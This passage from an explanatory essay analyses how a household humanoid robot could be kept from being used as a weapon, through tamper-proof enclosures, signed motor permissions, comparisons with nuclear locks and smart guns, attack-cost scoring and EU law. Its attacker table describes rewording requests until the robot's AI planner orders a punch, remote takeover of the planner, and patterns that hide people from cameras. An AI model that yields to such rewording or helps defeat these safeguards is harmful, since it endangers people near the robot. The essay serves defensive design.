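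Deriving the key from the enclosure solves that problem. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) studies covers of this kind, including a foil that wraps round a circuit board. The foil has two layers of copper tracks, each 0.1 millimetres wide. Slight irregularities where the tracks cross give 128 measurable differences in capacitance, and the device computes its key from these. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two tracks, which changes the key and leaves the stored secrets unreadable. An enclosure like this protects the device even while the power is off (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025).

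Heat also changes the measurements. Garb and colleagues found that warming a cover from 20 to 60 degrees shifted some readings by up to 1,500 units, while ordinary measurement noise was about 129. The device therefore needs an error-correcting code that tolerates small changes, but a code that tolerates too much will also correct the changes caused by drilling. In simulation, the code that Garb and colleagues designed left an attacker with a drill about 10^30 possibilities to try. That result is encouraging, though a drive in a robot's knee gets hot under heavy use, and the knee is also subject to impacts.

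A key derived from the enclosure has two weaknesses. Computing it may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, and the key has to pass through wires and registers that an attacker might probe. The strongest design would derive the key from the enclosure and use active sensors to detect tampering while the robot is on.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, which NIST published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is the standard American government buyers use for devices that protect keys. It has four levels, and the physical requirements below follow a primer by the chip maker AMD, *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024).

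| Level | Main physical requirement | What it would mean in the garage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Nothing to slow the man down |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | A broken seal that only he will see |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door | Erased keys if he takes off the cover, but perhaps not if he drills elsewhere |
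| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, and protection against fault injection | Erased keys wherever he tries to get in |

Level 2 suits a bank or a data centre, where somebody inspects the seals. The component in a household robot needs at least level 3, and preferably level 4, because only the owner will ever look at it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* found only four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. According to the paper, a state could probably get into even the best enclosures. An individual with a personal grudge is a much less capable attacker.

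A certificate at any level covers only the module that holds the keys, so a robot could have a component certified at level 4 and still have drives that accept commands from anyone.

### What nuclear weapons have in common with the robot

The most developed example of a machine that won't work without permission is the American nuclear weapon. Around 1960, inspectors in Europe found an allied pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. The only American there to stop him was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. The United States responded with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people the locks guard against, but says allies were the original motivation. The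 allied pilot, like a robot's owner, had legitimate possession of the machine.

The first links were attached to the weapon's wiring, but designers soon realised that somebody could wire around them. They moved the links deep inside the weapon, and later enclosed the link or the whole weapon in a protective skin. Piercing the skin or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until it goes back to the factory. The designers had given up on making the lock indestructible, and instead made the weapon stop working when someone tampers with the lock. Signed permissions have the same aim.

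Nuclear engineers use another principle, strong link and weak link, to prevent accidents. A strong link is a switch that keeps electricity from the firing circuit unless it receives a particular signal that stray voltage can't reproduce. A weak link is a part the weapon can't work without, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link fails before the strong link does, so the weapon is disabled before it can become dangerous. American weapons have two strong links. If each fails in one accident in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail in one accident in a million.

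A robot's motor drive could use the same idea against tampering. If one chip holds both the circuit that checks permissions and the circuit that switches the motor's transistors, someone who burns away the first also destroys the second, which he needs to turn the motor.

Some warheads also have sensors, and arm only after these detect the acceleration and free fall of a missile flight. The robot's drives could similarly require regular signed messages from one another, so that all the other drives would stop if the man replaced the electronics in one arm.

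The military resisted the locks because a weapon must work whenever the president orders it to, and never otherwise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. According to a well-known story, the unlocking code at American missile silos was 00000000 for years. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Bellovin objects that the story confuses permissive action links with "use control systems", which govern the launch. Whichever lock it was, the story is a good argument against any design that lets the person restrained by the lock set its code.

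Much of the rest doesn't carry over to a household. Soldiers guard nuclear weapons, so a lock may only have to hold until they arrive. Nobody will interrupt the man in the garage. The United States has a few thousand warheads and can afford to send one back to a weapons plant after a false alarm. Even so, almost 20 years after the links were invented, about half of its nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. A robot maker has to protect far more machines, at a price families will pay.

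The biggest difference between a disabled warhead and a disabled robot is that the robot still has its frame, gears and motors, and a thief can buy electronics to drive the motors. He would need a weapons laboratory to make the warhead usable again.

### Personalised guns

A personalised gun, which is meant to fire only for authorised users, is closer to a household robot in price and in who might get hold of it. The National Academies' *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns* describes the same two requirements that troubled the Joint Chiefs: the gun must fire when its owner wants it to and must not fire otherwise.

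The German company Armatix designed a pistol, the iP1, to fire only near a matching radio watch. Hackaday's *Smart Gun Beaten by Dumb Magnets* (2017) describes three ways a hacker called Plore defeated it that year. A $20 amplifier extended the watch's range, so the gun fired more than ten feet from it. A jammer blocked the watch's signal, so the owner couldn't fire the gun. Strong magnets moved the metal pin that blocked the firing mechanism, so the gun fired with no watch at all. IBTimes UK reports that the magnets cost $15 and the gun $1,500. WRAL TechWire's *Hacker cracks smart gun security to shoot it without approval* (2017) reports Armatix's reply that the attacks worked only in specific situations.

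Better encryption between the watch and the gun wouldn't have stopped the magnets, because the iP1 was a complete mechanical pistol that only a pin kept from firing. Similarly, a robot with ordinary drives is complete without its safety component and can still work once the component is removed.

The American company Biofire makes a pistol that recognises its user's fingerprint or face. RECOIL's *Biofire the World's First Smart Gun* says it has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or other radio that someone could relay or jam. More importantly, the trigger is only an electronic switch, so anyone who removes the electronics also removes the part that fires the gun. Electropages' *Can Biofire's Biometric Smart Gun Prevent Unauthorised Use of Firearms?* (2023) explains that the gun can fire only if it has power and recognises the user.

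This makes the gun harder to bypass, but hacked electronics might then fire it automatically, like a machine gun, whereas a pin can only block a shot. The state board that approved the Biofire for sale in Maryland raised this risk in its yearly review, *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025), noting that paintball gun owners can already buy replacement circuit boards that make their guns fire automatically. The board had asked Biofire for outside tests of how well the gun resists intrusion, and the company either couldn't provide them or wouldn't disclose them. The board's worry is reasonable, though nobody is known to have made a Biofire fire automatically.

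Robot designers face the same trade-off, and signed permissions avoid it only if the drives also require the motion controller's signature.

Personalising a gun is also easier in one respect. The gun lets its owner fire at any target, so it isn't designed to stop an owner who tampers with it in his garage.

### Replacing the electronics of 30 joints

The man can still get round signed permissions by fitting his own electronics to every joint. Suppose these cost £150 a joint, which is an invented figure:

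30 × £150 = £4,500

At two hours a joint, the work takes 60 hours, or about four full weekends. If he paid someone £25 an hour to do it, the total would be £6,000. He would probably download the new balancing software rather than write it.

Bypassing the unprotected robot in the earlier example cost $50 in wire and connectors, or about £40 at $1.30 to the pound. Signed permissions would raise the cost of the attack to £4,500, more than a hundred times as much. But that is only about a fifth of the price of Unitree's H2, which is £23,000 at the same rate, so someone who already owned a protected robot of that size would save a lot by converting it instead of buying an unprotected one. No maker appears to advertise a humanoid with drives that require signed permissions, and an attacker who didn't own a robot would buy an unprotected one.

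Cheaper robots lower the ceiling further. In July 2025, Unitree launched the R1, a humanoid of about 25 kilograms, at $5,900 (roughly £4,500). It is much smaller and weaker than an H2, so it can't do everything a converted H2 could, but it may be enough for someone who only wants a robot to carry a knife across a room.

The designer can also use this calculation to decide where to stop spending. If the man can replace a drive's electronics for £150, there is no point in protecting the keys inside that drive against an attack that costs £10,000. It is better to spend the money making the electronics hard to replace, for example by sealing them into the motor so that removing them ruins the windings. If he then has to buy motors too, at perhaps £400 each, the parts cost £16,500 and he is close to building his own robot.

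Having to spend four weekends and £4,500 would probably stop most people who are angry with a relative, but a patient owner with money can still turn the robot into a weapon. The protection is stronger against a remote intruder, who can't replace any joints, and a visitor with ten minutes, who can't replace thirty. If the keys and the component stay secure, both can stop the robot but can't make it move without approval.

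### What honest owners pay

Most owners will never attack their robots, and for them the protection is one more thing that can fail. At 500 commands a second, 30 joints need 15,000 permissions a second. If interference spoils one message in a million and the drives stop at the first missing permission, the robot stops about once a minute. The drive in the example therefore waits 10 milliseconds before stopping, long enough for five commands. Random interference would almost never spoil five in a row, but a loose connector can easily interrupt that many.

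False alarms are more serious, because the robot doesn't recover from them by itself. Suppose the component and the 30 drives each have a sealed enclosure, and each enclosure wrongly erases its keys once in 1,000 years. A single robot would then lose a key about once in 32 years, and a maker with 10,000 robots would leave about 310 customers a year without a working robot. Some of those customers would need the robot's help to get out of bed. Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric smart gun reaches pre-orders* reports a similar reliability problem in an early Biofire prototype, which twice failed to fire in a demonstration for Reuters.

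Repairs also cost more. Opening a sealed drive to replace a £5 connector erases its keys, so the repairer has to replace the whole drive. The new drive needs keys that match the rest of the robot. If only the maker can supply them, it can charge what it likes and decide who may repair its robots.

Drives don't need such strict control, however, because a genuine drive requires permissions no matter who installs it. The robot could accept any drive with the maker's digital certificate and set up new keys with it, without contacting the company. Owners and independent repairers could then fit genuine drives themselves, but they still couldn't use cheaper drives from other companies unless the maker had certified them.

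The component has to be hard to replace, because a false one could approve everything. The maker would have to authorise each replacement with its own key. Anyone who stole that key could sell false components that genuine drives would accept, and a government could order the maker to produce a false component. The Maryland board noticed a version of this problem when it considered how police would test-fire a personalised gun found at a crime scene. It reasoned that if the company could unlock the gun for them, the technology could be bypassed.

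The maker can reduce the danger by having each robot generate its everyday keys internally, so that the company never holds them, and by requiring several people to authorise a new component. But if a company that guards its own key well goes out of business, the key may be lost. Nobody could then authorise a replacement for a failed component, and an otherwise working £23,000 robot would be useful only for parts.

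## How to test the claim and what the law asks

If a maker sells a humanoid with signed permissions as "unweaponisable", nobody can test that claim until the maker specifies the attacker, the time and money the attacker may spend, and the result that counts as failure. For example, the maker could claim that a visitor who spends a month and £10,000 preparing on another robot of the same model, and then has ten minutes with this one, can't make it strike anyone.

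A laboratory can test that claim by giving skilled people the month and the money. If one of them succeeds, the claim is false, but if they all fail, the test shows only that the component withstood that much effort. Nobody broke Raspberry Pi's chip in the first month of its contest, but someone did after the contest was extended and the prize doubled.

Some attacks, such as rewording a request until the planner accepts it, depend partly on luck. If n such attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 failures in a row to show that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. They would also have to choose their attempts as an attacker would, rather than at random.

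An attack can have no effect, stop the robot, leave it unguarded but still following its planner, or let the attacker command it directly.

A maker who claims that nobody can use the robot to cause harm has to count the last two as failures. A "stopped" result is also a failure if a two-legged robot falls on someone.

### Scoring the effort of an attack

The makers of chips for bank cards have faced this problem for decades, because a criminal can take a card home and keep it as long as he likes. European certification bodies have a laboratory attack the chip. The laboratory then scores each successful attack for its attack potential, meaning the effort it takes. It gives points for time, expertise, inside knowledge of the design, access (how many cards the attacker needs, since he may ruin some) and equipment. It scores each of these twice:

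attack potential = points for working the attack out + points for repeating it

This division matches the one in the earlier cost model, between developing an attack and changing each robot. Using an expert adds 5 points to the first part and 4 to the second, while using a layman adds none. A chip gets no rating if an attack scoring below 16 succeeds against it. To get the top rating, "high", it must resist every attack scoring below 31.

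The table applies the smartcard points to three attacks on a robot. The scores are rough estimates for an attacker who has no inside knowledge and ruins few parts.

| Attack | Working it out | Repeating it | Total | Best rating possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cable past the component, with ordinary drives | 5 | 7 | 12 | None |
| Replacing the electronics of 30 joints | 11 | 10 | 21 | Enhanced-basic |
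| Attacking a hardened chip with a laser | 13 | 12 | 25 | Moderate |

In the second row, an expert needs more than a month (5 points for time and 5 for expertise) but only ordinary tools (1 point) to develop the new electronics and balancing software. Somebody with moderate skill can then repeat the work over four weekends (6 points for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for tools).

As with cost, the easiest attack sets the robot's rating, so the robot scores 12 with ordinary drives and 21 with signed permissions. Once experts publish their methods, only the points for repeating them count. The scores fall to 7, 10 and 12, and the gap between the easiest and hardest attack shrinks from 13 points to 5. For a household product, the middle column may therefore matter more than the total.

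IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Security level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with the same means and knowledge but extensive resources and high motivation.

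The man in the garage doesn't fit any of these levels, because he has the modest skills of level 2 but the motivation of level 4. The standards also assume that the machine's owner wants it protected. At the higher levels, a device has to report tampering to recipients the owner can choose, so in a home the reports would go to the man doing the tampering.

### One robot and four attackers

One example is a 70-kilogram two-legged humanoid with the main protections described so far. Its safety component is a gate with no radio. When the gate refuses a command, it latches shut and a fixed routine lowers the robot to the floor. The drives need signatures from both the motion controller and the component, except during the descent, which has its own signer. The component erases its keys when someone opens it. Updating its software requires the maker's signature and someone pressing a button inside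 the robot.

No such robot appears to exist, so every result for the whole machine is partly a judgement. The last column gives any published evidence for the step that decides the result.

| Attacker | What he tries | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Sends the component altered software, using a stolen signing key | No effect | Judgement |
| Remote intruder | Takes over the planner and motion controller and orders a punch | Stopped | Evidence for the takeover, from the Unitree G1; judgement for the refusal |
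| Ordinary user | Finds a wording that makes the planner order a punch | Stopped, or unguarded if the component misjudges the punch | Evidence from software checkers in simulated homes |
| Visitor with ten minutes | Wires around the component | Stopped | Judgement |
| Visitor with ten minutes | Opens the component to get its keys | Stopped | Evidence from enclosures for other devices |
| Visitor with ten minutes | Puts up a pattern that hides a person from the cameras | Unguarded while it works | Evidence from other machines |
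| Owner | Attacks the component's chip with a laser | Unguarded, or commanded if he also controls the motion controller | Evidence from a comparable chip |
| Owner | Replaces the electronics of every joint | Commanded | Judgement |
| Visitor or owner | Straps a knife to the arm | Unguarded against the knife | Judgement |

The ordinary user is the most worrying attacker in the table, because he needs neither tools nor money. In the simulated homes tested by Wang, Wang and colleagues, even the best checker failed to stop some attacks from causing harm. If the robot's safety component did no better, a user could spend an evening rewording his request until one version got through. A punch may be easier to recognise than the fires and poisonings in those tests, but showing that would take a few thousand attempts. A remote intruder who controls the planner can look for the same mistakes.

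The "stopped" results aren't all harmless either, because the intruder can order the punch while the robot is on the stairs.

A maker of this robot could claim that nobody can move the motors over a network without the component's approval. That claim would be useful, and a laboratory could test it. The maker couldn't truthfully claim that nobody can use the robot to do harm.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

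The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, makers follow a 2006 directive. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, reports in its notice *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a July 2026 reform of AI law left the January 2027 date unchanged.

The new law requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also record any intervention in that software. This includes authorised interventions, according to *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas. Such a record could help the police investigate an assault, but it wouldn't prevent one.

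The rule on intentional corruption doesn't specify whose intention counts. The section on control systems requires them to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", which probably doesn't cover attempts by the robot's owner.

Other passages in the law come closer to covering an owner who tampers with the robot. Makers must prevent operators, a term that includes anyone who adjusts or repairs the machine, from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. Protective devices must "not be easy to by-pass". If part of such a device fails or is missing, the machine must not start, or must stop if it is already running. Together, these rules seem to forbid a robot that works normally after its owner unplugs the component. They probably don't require a maker to stop somebody who spends four weekends replacing the drives, because the rule only forbids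 devices that are easy to bypass.

The European Union's definition of a "safety component" covers parts sold separately that are "not necessary in order for that product to function", or that ordinary parts could replace. A component that the robot's drives can't work without might therefore fall outside the definition, although the robot's maker would still have to meet the rules for control systems.

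The law may also not apply to home robots. It excludes household appliances covered by European rules on electrical or radio equipment, and the radio rules cover almost anything with Wi-Fi. European standards have so far treated personal care robots as machinery, but a maker could argue that a humanoid that cooks and does the laundry is a household appliance.

### The delay in the rules for AI

The AI-specific legal requirements for machinery have been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", took effect on 27 July 2026 and removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general AI law. According to EUROGIP, the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The reform addresses a real problem, since Perlo and colleagues had complained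 in 2025 that the two laws overlapped in a confusing way.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that workers may wait two years for protection they would otherwise have had. They imagine a forklift truck with AI braking that fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. Their complaint about the delay is fair, but the example is weaker because the Machinery Regulation will already require certain self-learning machines to record their safety decisions and keep the data for a year. It also requires self-learning safety components to go through its stricter approval procedures.

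Another weakness of the reform is its new definition for the AI Act, under which an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. Systems meant solely for convenience or to assist the user don't count. If the Commission copies this definition into the rules for machinery, a maker who promises to protect the brother could face stricter duties than one who describes the robot's refusals as a convenience.

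### The Cyber Resilience Act and the factory standard

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts that can connect to a device or network. A September note from the law firm Morrison & Foerster, *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026), still gave 11 December 2027 as the Act's main application date. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

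That should help against remote intruders, because a maker can no longer keep quiet about an attack on its robots. It does nothing about the man in the garage, because he is both the robot's owner and its user. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if somebody has used it without the system owner's permission, and its security requirements protect programs and commands against changes "not authorised by the user".

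ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Makers who follow it are expected to consider cyberattacks that could make a robot unsafe. But standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and this one excludes household robots. In a factory, the employer decides who has authorised access. The standards for balancing robots are still in preparation.

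None of these rules clearly requires a household robot to resist an owner determined to use it as a weapon. Product law mostly treats the owner as the person to protect. An owner who has a robot hit somebody still commits assault, but criminal law usually applies only after the attack.

### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022, six companies signed an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, according to *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), a statement by Open Robotics published on Robohub. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk. Drives that reject unapproved commands would be one such feature, but no signatory appears to have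 announced any.

The letter did not object to technologies that governments already use for defence and policing. Boston Dynamics still works with police forces and armies on tasks such as inspecting bombs. Its conditions of sale go further than the pledge, because they forbid customers to use its robots to harm or intimidate people, and that would include harm from a punch. The company admits its own commitment isn't enough, and in 2023 it backed a bill in Massachusetts to ban armed robots, with exceptions for the military.

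Unitree's record shows how little a seller's promise binds its buyers. In 2023, American marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that observers identified as a Unitree. In 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying a rifle at an exercise with Cambodia, and the robot closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the Chinese military, and neither case proves that it broke its word, because armies can buy through resellers. The video of the H2-X fighting an intruder doesn't prove it either, since the robot carries no weapon, but a company worried about misuse might have chosen a different advertisement.

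Some companies openly build humanoids for armies. The American firm Foundation develops its Phantom for military as well as industrial work. An army wouldn't want a component that blocks every blow, though it might accept something like Arkin's governor, which permits force within the laws of war. The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, so civilian rules won't require a component in these robots, and a private buyer who gets one second-hand will have none to remove.

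### Robots that anyone can build

Someone who wants to use a humanoid robot as a weapon may not need to buy one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have published the design of the Berkeley Humanoid Lite, which people can build with a 3D printer and parts costing less than $5,000. It is about 0.8 metres tall and weighs about 16 kilograms, so it would be a poor weapon, but someone could publish a larger design in the same way. Even if that design included a safety component, a builder could leave it out.

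Under European law, a person who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as its manufacturer. Someone who builds a humanoid at home for their own use would therefore have to assess its risks and protect its safety software against corruption, though it is hard to imagine who would check.

Righetti and Boulanin (2026) describe how openly available work has already reached armies and armed groups in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, a free flight-control program, in attack drones, and a version of ROS, a widely used collection of open robot software, supports American military robots. Righetti and Boulanin argue that the danger depends on how much work someone must still do to misuse the material. A theoretical paper needs a lot of engineering before it can be used to hurt anyone, while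 a mature program that can control many types of robot is nearly "misuse-ready".

Software licences do little to stop people turning robots into weapons. Open Robotics, which maintains ROS, acknowledges in a statement published by Robohub that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit the use of its software in weapons. A licence could forbid such use, but it is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to commit assault.

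### Restricting what robots can do

If components can be left out and pledges don't bind buyers, governments could restrict the robots themselves. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run an AI as capable as a person. An attacker who hijacked millions of these could do almost anything with them, while robots that lack one of the three features would be less useful to him. The researchers therefore favour specialised robots and want makers to justify each capability they add. They would ban the civilian sale of armed general-purpose robots with such an AI, and might ban robots with all three features from some sensitive places.

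They admit that most of these restrictions have an economic cost and that enforcing them would be difficult. Makers could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors couldn't check millions of robots.

Restricting the onboard computer forces the planner to run somewhere else, which also conflicts with disconnecting the robot from the internet. An owner could get round the restriction with a computer in a cupboard, connected by Wi-Fi. Limits on strength and mobility would protect the brother better but would make the robot less useful.

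Vermeer and colleagues also suggest that robots accept updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. This resembles the button inside the robot and would prevent many remote attacks. Their proposal for a wireless shutdown signal is riskier. The police could use it to stop a hijacked robot, but anyone who stole the codes could stop every robot in the area, including robots on stairs, which might fall.

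### The case for openness and owners' control

Restrictions also hinder people who mean no harm. Righetti and Boulanin think that closing robotics research indiscriminately would be "very damaging", because openness lets researchers reproduce results and gives more people a chance to contribute. They suggest intermediate measures, such as releasing work in stages or giving the riskiest material only to people whose identity and purpose the researchers have checked. These measures seem right for software that would make a robot much easier to misuse, although they can't withdraw what is already public.

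Openness also improves security. Laflamme and Mayoral-Vilches found flaws in Unitree's robots by examining them in ways a strict maker might have tried to prevent. If a robot erased its keys whenever a researcher opened it, such flaws might stay hidden until a criminal found them. Makers can reduce this risk by publishing the component's design and selling test units with worthless keys.

Owners have another reason to want control, which is that a robot that runs only software signed by its maker gives that company power inside the home. The company could block cheaper repairs, end support for an older model or, as DJI did with its no-fly zones, loosen the rules for everyone. An owner who can replace the software doesn't have to trust the company for the robot's whole life. This is a serious argument, and most of it applies to the planner, the cameras and the network connection. Owners should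 be able to change those, inspect the safety component's code, refuse its updates and switch the robot off.

It is much weaker when applied to the component's ability to stop the robot from hitting someone, because the brother lives with the risk and never agreed to it. Car owners may modify their engines, but many countries still require working brakes and inspect them regularly. A similar inspection could find missing components or unfamiliar drives in a robot, but only if the man brought it in to be inspected.
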